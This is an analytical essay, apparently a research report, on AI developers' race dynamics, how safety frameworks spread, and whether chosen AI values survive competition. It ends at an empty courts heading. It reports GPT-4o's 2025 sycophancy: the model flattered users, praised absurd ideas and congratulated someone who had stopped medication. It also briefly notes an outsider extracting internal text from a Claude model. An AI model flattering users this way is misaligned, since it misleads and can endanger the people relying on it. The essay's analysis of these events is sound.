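A firm that is three months ahead loses the same share of its stake as a firm with no lead. A firm that is a year ahead loses more points than either, because a month makes the most difference when the firm's chance is near one half. But its stake is larger, so it loses a slightly smaller share. A firm would need a lead of about 27 months to halve the share it loses.

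No developer had a lead like that in late 2026. Even the best open-weight models were only about four months behind, a gap that Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Gan's sensitivity is roughly right, no leading developer would lose much less by waiting than its rivals would.

Waiting can still be worthwhile despite these losses. Discounting adds about 0.75% to each loss in the table. In a scenario with a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a firm level with its rivals would break even if its delay raised that chance to about 27.1%. A firm 36 months ahead would break even at 25.7%. A test that made a large difference to safety would therefore be worth the delay for any of these firms. The lead matters mainly for precautions with a modest benefit.

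### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the sensitivity of 0.075, which does not come from market data, because it makes three firms put half their computing power into research, given an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk. Those inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative.

He also runs the model with a 25% risk. The hurdle is then only 1.7% a month, which implies a contest sensitivity of about 0.01. At that value, a three-month delay lowers the chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points for a firm that is neither ahead nor behind, and the firm loses 1% of its stake. Changing this one assumption cuts the loss from the delay to about a seventh.

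If the contest is more decisive, firms face more pressure and a lead is worth more. With a sensitivity of 0.3, four times Gan's figure, a firm level with its rivals would lose 25% of its stake from the same delay, while a firm with a year's lead would lose only 5%. The second premise therefore fits a winner-take-all market best. If customers switch easily to the next good model, a lead does little to relieve the pressure, but every firm also loses less by waiting.

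A lead would not help at all if the probability of catastrophe were below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality would be enough by themselves to push firms to use more than half their computing power. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

Even at 75%, how much of the danger the contest explains depends on whether it is removed from the model before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39%. The two effects multiply each other, so neither figure is the single correct one.

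Gan's firms also start level and choose one research share for the whole period. They earn nothing from customers during that time, so the model omits the sales a real developer would lose during a delay. Gan lists visible leads among the things that could change his results. The table above therefore applies his formula to a situation his main model does not cover.

### When one firm slows down alone

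The table does not account for how rivals might react. Gan fixes one of the three firms at a lower research share and works out what the other two would then choose.

| Research share of the restrained firm | Research share of each rival | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three kept to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
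| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Near-total restraint by one firm lowers the risk by 18 points, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this comes from the firm itself creating less danger. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 61% if the rivals had not reacted at all, so their slowing down accounts for only four of the 18 points.

Rivals can also speed up when one firm holds back. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises toward one half, where an extra month makes the most difference, so it has a reason to hurry. But it also has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the firms are roughly level and the restraint is small, rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the base value, where *N* is the number of firms, and speed up when it is worth less.

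With three firms, that threshold is 3, exactly the value in Gan's main scenario, so a very small restraint changes nothing there. With four firms, it is 8. The more rivals there are, the larger the prize must be before one firm's restraint encourages restraint by the others.

Putting more computing power into safety has a similar weakness if nothing limits the firms' speed. In Gan's model, when every firm must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the firms raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. For this reason, he expects that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

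Gan divides the danger equally among the firms, which may understate what a leader can do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where all the danger comes from the most advanced model, a leader's pause stops the danger from growing, at least until the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh find that whether the leader benefits from pausing depends on how far its model is past the safety threshold. If the model is only slightly past it, the leader may do best to stop, let its rival catch up and then advance with it at the speed of safety research. If the model is far past it, waiting means too much lost growth and continued exposure to the danger, so the leader keeps racing.

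In this model, a leader that pauses uses up its lead, so it can pause only once. If its rival would never slow down, slowing down even briefly is worthwhile for the leader only when the danger is very high.

A leader might also share some of its technology with a rival in exchange for the rival leaving the race. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Stafford and Trager in which a leader has a reason to do this if the rival is not too close behind. The deal would turn a temporary lead into a lasting reduction in competition, though competition authorities would probably object if it were made between companies.

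### An experiment with people who fall behind

The models assume that firms calculate and maximize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence of how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half.

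Unsafe development also earned players more right away. Two players who both chose it earned 2 units each, compared with 1 each if both chose safe development. If only one chose it, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. The main regression, a statistical model of what predicted each choice, covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

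The data did not support the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, people in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%. The researchers also expected people's taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict how they would play, but it did not.

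They found the effect of falling behind only when they explored the data afterwards. In the fullest version of the regression, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This supports the second premise, but the evidence is weak:

- The p-value was 0.048, just inside the usual limit of 0.05. When the regression left out what each player had done in the first round, it rose to 0.113.
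- The estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen safe development. For a player who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the same regression points slightly the other way, so that a bigger lead went with more unsafe play.
- Simpler versions of the regression, which do not separate these situations, also point the other way, though not reliably.

One difficulty is that a player's position in the race partly reflects earlier risk-taking, since winners chose unsafe development more often than losers did. The paper's title overstates these results.

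The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In the same regression, a player who had just played safe had about 80% higher odds of choosing unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it. This result is also exploratory, and the researchers warn against concluding from it that one round affected the next. But it suggests that a leader may feel more pressure from seeing a rival take risks than from the size of the gap.

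The experiment also left out the harm that matters most in the AI case, which is the harm a disaster could do to the rival and everyone else. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. The players competed for a few pounds over about nine rounds, and nobody can say how many months of lead one step represents.

### Why a leader may not know its lead

A firm can use its lead only if it knows roughly how long the lead is, and public rankings are a poor guide when the scores are close. In March 2026, the four highest-rated companies on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, ranged from Anthropic at 1,503 points to OpenAI at 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

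Converting scores into months adds another uncertainty. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models only every few weeks or months, and that two models rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst can compare the trailing model with the frontier model that scores just above it, which makes the gap look too short, or with the one just below it, which makes the gap look too long. Another option is to fit smooth curves to both sets of releases. When the gap is only a few months, the choice of method can make a large difference.

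The greater problem is that rivals' best models may be private. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its public models during those weeks would have underestimated its progress. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and a leader has to allow for the chance that any rival has a similar unannounced model.

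A leader may lose first place during a pause it thought was safe if it overestimates its lead, or rush for no reason if it underestimates it. A company that badly wants to stay in front will probably use a low estimate, which leaves it less room than its real lead would allow.

Outside evaluators could narrow the uncertainty, but have not yet done so for the companies themselves. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the testing group METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about their pace of progress. METR wrote a separate private report for each company. The companies decided what private information METR could publish, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on capability or safety.

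## How one developer's practice becomes an industry norm

Anthropic built much of its strategy on a version of the third premise, that rivals copy the leader. It calls this a race to the top, which Anthropic (2026) defines as a situation where companies have reason to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. The argument is roughly that a developer that takes safety seriously builds models as good as anyone's, which proves that precautions don't ruin a business. Customers, job applicants and governments then ask other developers why they don't take the same precautions, and those developers adopt them to keep up. If one of them goes further, the first company has to respond.

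Amodei gave his main example in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that Anthropic had published the first safety framework and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. He added that Anthropic sometimes follows their lead.

### How a practice gets from one company to another

A company that doesn't want to adopt a safety measure has a harder time calling it impractical or too expensive once a competitor has adopted it, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards that include classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that it did this alone and at reasonable cost, and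 that some other companies have since added similar classifiers.

But such a demonstration also shows rivals how much a measure costs, and they have little reason to copy an expensive one. Anthropic sets a similar limit on copying others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, reports that the company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it works better and costs about the same. Discouraging results can also influence rivals. Anthropic now says that one company may be unable to provide some of the protections Anthropic once planned for more dangerous models, and any rival that would rather not try can cite that statement.

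Buyers can spread a practice by coming to expect it. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses wanting a model that wouldn't behave unpredictably or make things up. A later profile in Fortune called Anthropic "the AI company for business" and had a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Large customers that get a reliable model from one supplier will probably ask other suppliers for the same. But they have much less reason to ask for a safeguard against biological weapons, because it mostly protects other people.

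Employees may care more about those strangers, and good researchers are scarce. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 partly because he thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and about fourteen of its researchers followed him. A company that wants to keep such people has a reason to match a rival's promises. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators.

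A company can copy another's framework document more easily than its safeguards, and Anthropic encourages such copying. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that risk governance should be "exportable", and Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Lawmakers can then require what began as a voluntary practice. This is easier when several companies already follow it, because those companies can't plausibly call it unworkable. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call for developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework. A law also applies to companies that would never have copied a rival voluntarily. But it may require only the outline of the practice. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe their danger thresholds and lets them choose what those thresholds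 are.

Suppliers and business partners could also insist on a practice. Anthropic works with the cloud platforms that sell Claude to make sure they run the same classifiers, but this extends the safeguard only to more copies of Claude, not to competing models. Competitors cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Members have agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous new capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the forum did not specify which companies had shared what. There is little public evidence that any frontier developer has adopted a burdensome measure because a partner demanded it.

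### Twelve safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best test of the premise, because many companies adopted them and the dates are public. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023. In that version, Anthropic promised to pause if its models approached a new level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready.

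OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, and Meta's framework in February 2025, after seventeen months. Amodei's "few months" is fairly accurate for OpenAI but much too short for Meta.

At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025. The number was still twelve in December, and Williams and Freund gave the same figure in early 2026, counting Anthropic and eleven others.

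Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM has only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have no framework either. Publishing a framework has become a norm among the leading American developers, but not among their main Chinese competitors.

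### What the others copied

Most of the frameworks share the conditional form of Anthropic's policy, and excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show that some of the thresholds are also similar. Anthropic set one at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's equivalent is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, set its own at a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon.

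Meta's threshold is looser. It applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might not qualify if a competitor's model were already as dangerous.

METR counted how many frameworks include each common element. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The results differ a good deal, because a company can include an element in its framework and commit to very little on it.

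| Element | Frameworks that include it (METR) | Scores for detail and commitment (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| How often to test models | 9 of 12 | Seven companies score 10% or less |
| When to halt development | 8 of 12 | Eight score 25% or less on commitments to pause |
| Protecting the trained model from theft | 11 of 12 | From 0% to 74% |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Seven score 0% on internal audit, and eight score 0% on having an executive risk officer |

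Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are failing to adopt known practices, since banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out long ago how to use risk officers and auditors. Hiring a few such people would cost a frontier developer very little money, but it would limit executives' freedom, because a risk officer with real authority can refuse a release that the chief executive wants. Only Anthropic's framework described such an officer in any detail, and more than two years after the first version, the other developers had not copied it.

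The leading developers also did not adopt good practices from companies behind them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. G42, for instance, committed to annual external audits and set up a risk committee of senior managers. One explanation is that a company with weaker models can promise more because it faces less pressure to keep its promises. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a firm with a vague framework may be either more or less careful in practice than it appears.

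Delaying a finished product is a more expensive kind of restraint. Amodei says that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months in 2022 because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race, and that the delay had real commercial consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. Anthropic had not announced Claude at the time, so the delay could hardly have set an example for other developers, but it does show what a company can lose by holding back when its competitors don't.

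### Did Anthropic cause the spread?

Anthropic says that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones. The order of events fits this claim, but Dubach points out that the frameworks might resemble one another because the companies faced similar regulatory pressure. METR, which was promoting the idea in 2023, could also have persuaded several companies independently. Three months is a short time to write such a policy, so OpenAI may have started before it saw Anthropic's.

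The later frameworks are easier to explain by the Seoul commitments than by Anthropic's example. Companies in Seoul promised to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after Seoul, including Meta's about a week before the Paris summit, and METR's count then did not change from March to December. Companies responding to Anthropic's example or to their customers would have had no obvious reason to hurry before the deadline and stop after it. All twelve publishers also signed the commitments.

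Still, what the governments asked for closely resembled what three companies had already written. Most likely, METR and Anthropic supplied a workable model, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made it look normal, and governments then got most of the others to sign up. If so, Anthropic's example mattered a good deal, but mainly because it gave governments something to ask for, and much less because it made competitors try to outdo one another.

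Anthropic wasn't the market leader either. In 2023 Fortune's interviewer remarked that people might not know Claude as well as ChatGPT or Google's Bard, and TIME titled a later interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog*. A developer evidently doesn't have to lead the market to start a norm. A market leader might have more influence, since more people watch it, but we can't tell from this case.

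Anthropic could go first because the policy placed little burden on it at the time. Its models in 2023 were well short of the levels that would have required the most expensive safeguards. By February 2026 they were much closer, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy this too, and use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The history of safety frameworks is therefore decent evidence that developers, with some help from governments, copy a practice that is easy to adopt, but very weak evidence that they would copy a burdensome one.

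Dubach expects copying to become rarer, because rivals have less incentive to imitate Anthropic now that it competes with them for large contracts. It seems at least as plausible that copying will become more common, because a company with billions in revenue is harder to dismiss as a special case than a small one, whose precautions show little about what a large company can afford.

### Value documents spread less far

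Value documents allow a rough comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI went first here too, but no summit set a deadline. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. It had 58 principles in about 1,200 words and borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that DeepMind had written for its Sparrow chatbot. OpenAI followed on 8 May 2024 with the Model Spec, which is now about 28,000 words long. OpenAI published five revisions in 2025 and licenses the text for anyone to reuse.

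Before Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, an outsider had extracted an internal text about Claude's character from one of the company's models, and Anthropic had confirmed that the text was genuine. That may have given Anthropic a reason to publish besides any wish to set an example.

The Future of Life Institute checked nine leading developers and found no other detailed value document as of June 2026. The table lists these findings alongside the dates of the safety frameworks.

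| Developer | First safety framework | First value document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | Promised |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | None |
| Mistral | None, though it signed the Seoul commitments | None |
| Z.ai | None, though it signed the Seoul commitments | None |
| Alibaba | None | None |
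| DeepSeek | None | None |

Five of the nine have a framework and only two have a value document, even though Anthropic published its first constitution before its framework. This supports the view that the Seoul commitments were a major reason frameworks spread, but doesn't prove it. Companies may be less willing to publish a value document, since stating in advance how their model will handle contested questions gives critics something to quote.

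Some developers may also have written value documents without publishing them. The EU's code of practice asks companies to specify the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. But companies submit this in a report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may never see the report. Google, Mistral and xAI have signed the part of the code that contains this requirement.

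OpenAI may have followed Anthropic in publishing what it wants from its models, but it did not adopt the same values. OpenAI's Model Spec relies on a detailed order of authority among instructions, while Anthropic's new constitution favours good judgment over strict rules.

### Safer is not the same as safe enough

In April 2025, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* that competition can make AI companies safer. He gave the example that once one company finds a fix for unreliable models, its rivals have to hurry to find one too. But he argued that this pressure does not make every developer safe enough, and gave Meta's seventeen-month wait as one example. He called for minimum safety practices for all frontier developers.

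Anthropic can reply that it never promised its example would do more than create pressure. Adler knew of no case of Anthropic claiming that a race to the top would be enough. By its own account, the company originally hoped that voluntary policies would become industry standards or shape new laws, and it expected to need governments for the most demanding safeguards. Anthropic therefore did not overclaim, but Adler's objection still applies to anyone who hopes that a leader's example will be enough.

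The objection is more serious for some risks than for others. If a few large developers make their assistants more honest, their users benefit whatever other developers do, so even partial copying is worthwhile. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the least careful developer whose model is good enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public models in December 2026. METR lists the companies with a published framework and the signatories without one, and Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, is on neither list. Unless Moonshot has comparable protections, a safeguard adopted by all twelve companies with frameworks might delay such a person by only a few months.

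## Whether a developer's choice of AI values survives competition

A developer can think hard about how its models should behave and then find that customers prefer a model that behaves differently. A government may also refuse to buy a model that comes with conditions. If these pressures are strong enough, a leading developer will end up with much the same values as its rivals, whatever values it starts with.

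Sceptics expect competition and law to limit a developer's choice of AI values. Companies usually give customers what they want, and those that don't tend to lose business to those that do. Laws restrict companies further. Both pressures already affect chatbots, and sceptics see no reason why they should weaken as AI improves. They also doubt that a single team will build the first AGI and choose its values, since they expect capability to rise gradually at several companies.

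The sceptics allow for some exceptions. Frontier models are so expensive to train that a few companies may dominate the industry, a government could take over AI development, and AI companies may become rich enough to influence politics. But if the sceptics are broadly right, anyone who wants AI to have better values should worry less about the beliefs of chief executives and more about laws and the structure of the market.

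In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) treat this as the main objection to their view that AI character will have a large effect on society. They add that users limit the effect too. Someone who wants to seize power will typically ignore a model's objections or tell it to act differently. Users can also split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces, or fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. They accept that these pressures considerably narrow the range of possible characters, but give four reasons to think that developers still have a real choice. Two hard examples help to test those reasons.

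### An AI asked how to vote

Many people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for have only weak views about the candidates or how to choose between them. As MacAskill and Davidson point out, such people would be happy with many kinds of answer. One model might recommend a candidate, while another might set out each party's case or ask what the user cares about most. Few users would switch to a competitor over this, so the developer can choose how its model answers. If 20 million people asked and the style of answer changed one vote in 200, the developer's choice would change 100,000 votes.

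This supports their most general reply, that competition constrains developers only loosely. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in character, and all have customers.

But political parties care about these answers even if most users don't. If a model leaned towards one party, the other would soon complain, and it might be in government. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer has the most freedom over answers that nobody powerful cares about. MacAskill and Davidson's example is metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, where the public hardly cares what an AI says.

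They also suggest that at the crucial time there may be only one leading company, free of the usual competitive pressure. That would take a much longer lead than any developer had in late 2026. A company with no commercial rivals would still have to deal with its government.

Their point about speed does not depend on such a lead. If AI advances fast enough, the market may not have time to eliminate choices that cost a company only a little. This protects bad choices as well as good ones, so it suggests that developers' values matter without suggesting that those values will be good.

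### An AI in a constitutional crisis

In 1991 the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to face similar decisions. In one of their scenarios, a general tells the AI managing a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. A model that obeys the law itself, but has no rule against building systems that don't, carries out the order, while a model with a different character refuses and reports him.

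Ordinary customers would never notice the difference between these two models. MacAskill and Davidson base another reply on this point, arguing that some changes cost a developer almost nothing and could do a great deal of good in rare situations. Constitutional crises are rare, so market pressure does not directly shape how a model behaves in one.

The weakness of this reply is that the army is also a customer. Refusing becomes expensive once a powerful buyer objects, and the army is the buyer most likely to run into the refusal and can ask about it before signing a contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon began to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". During a constitutional crisis, the two sides often disagree about what is lawful, so a clause like that may leave the decision to whoever controls the military's lawyers.

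Still, a buyer can't always replace a model quickly. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude from its systems, whereas the 1991 Soviet coup attempt lasted three days. A coup leader who had not checked the installed model in advance could be stuck with its values for the whole crisis. The delay would not help if the army also had a more obedient model installed. One developer's refusal therefore protects much less than a refusal shared by every supplier.

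The reply also assumes that training works in situations that were not part of it. A developer can simulate a coup, but it cannot know that a model that refuses in the simulation will also refuse in a real coup.

### What people come to expect

MacAskill and Davidson argue that early choices can also shape later demand. The public has no firm expectations yet about how AI should behave. People may come to expect AI to have ethical commitments and be horrified when it helps with something unethical. Or they may see it as a tool that should do anything legal, in which case companies would build it that way. Either expectation, once established, could sustain itself through regulation, the data companies collect for training, and the use of older models to help develop newer ones.

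In the voting example, people used to an assistant that never names a candidate might find one that does partisan, while people used to recommendations might find the first assistant evasive.

By this argument, the market leader has more influence than the developer with the best model. ChatGPT has a far larger audience than Claude, so it has probably done more to shape what people see as normal AI behaviour.

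It is less clear that expectations would last. MacAskill and Davidson cite nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition as evidence that opinion can change. But people changed their minds about nuclear power and DDT after years of use, which suggests that they could also abandon a good early norm for AI.

Their remaining proposal, which they call compromise alignment, is to settle terms with powerful actors before a crisis. Developers would look for rules that a broad coalition of these actors could accept, get them to commit early, and ideally let them verify that the models comply. The US government, for example, would not accept an AI that might try to overthrow it. In a constitutional crisis, it would be harder to accuse a model of taking sides if it followed rules both parties had approved beforehand. But a government can change its mind after it has agreed, as the Pentagon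 did with Anthropic.

### When users prefer flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. It praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

In two public statements, OpenAI explained what had happened. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce higher-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thought the new score had weakened the influence of another score that had been limiting sycophancy.

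The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because the other results were good. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the launch, and later admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to measure.

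OpenAI could favor flattery without anyone deciding that the revenue justified it, because the company only had to trust figures on what users liked. It was unwilling to accept a slightly worse result in a user trial for the sake of honesty when only a few testers had doubts. Public ridicule then made flattery worse for the company than honesty, and OpenAI reversed itself within days. Milder flattery might have drawn no ridicule and stayed in place.

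When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the warmer GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure somewhat understates demand, because people on the free plan could no longer choose GPT-4o, but it suggests that few users were devoted to it.

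Ordinary users also prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more inclined to use the model again, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A developer that trains for candour may therefore lose users who would be better off with its model.

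Advertising could increase the revenue a developer loses by making its model candid. A company that sells advertisements earns more when people talk to its model for longer, and flattery is one way to keep them talking. Subscriptions also reward a company for keeping its customers, but a subscriber who talks to the model for longer costs more to serve and pays the same fee. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It says that they don't influence the model's answers and that it doesn't optimize for time spent in the app. Anthropic announced that Claude would remain free of advertising.

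The incentive does not prove that advertisements have made ChatGPT more flattering. Anthropic's promise not to advertise costs it much less revenue than the same promise would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, while about nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing.

### Google's weapons pledge

Military customers put a different kind of pressure on a developer's values, because one buyer can bring in as much revenue as millions of users. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

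The pledge cost Google some business. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge may not account for all of the lost business.

Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead its development. By then, OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military uses, and Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies.

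Google's pledge lasted more than six years, a long time in this industry, but it did not become a norm. Google made the pledge under pressure from employees, when military work was a small part of its business, and dropped it when the military's demand for AI was growing and its main competitors were willing to supply the military. The prohibition had not reduced the Pentagon's demand and had left the work to other companies.

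### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept a narrower set of limits under much more pressure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began, based mainly on facts that neither side contested. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

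That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

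Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Hours after the initial break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. According to its published description of the contract, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI relies on existing law and on safeguards it runs itself to prevent domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its limits to hold even if the law allowed the use. Critics said OpenAI's terms left broad room for military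 use, including surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Together they show how little a lead can help a developer against a government. The government can buy another model if the developer's is replaceable, and has a reason to take control of it if it isn't. MacAskill and Davidson's hope that a single leading company might escape the usual pressure addresses the risk of being replaced but not the risk of the government taking control.

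Anthropic's lead did keep the government interested in working with it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. But Anthropic still did not get the two limits it wanted.

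The dispute also suggests that terms settled early may not last. Anthropic's limits were part of its terms when the same administration signed the 2025 agreement, and within months the Pentagon wanted them removed. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a military AI that succeeds because it follows clear public rules developed with bipartisan support. Anthropic's limits were clear, but the company set them itself, and no law or bipartisan agreement backed them. A rule with wider support might have survived, though this case provides no evidence either way.

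### What the courts decided

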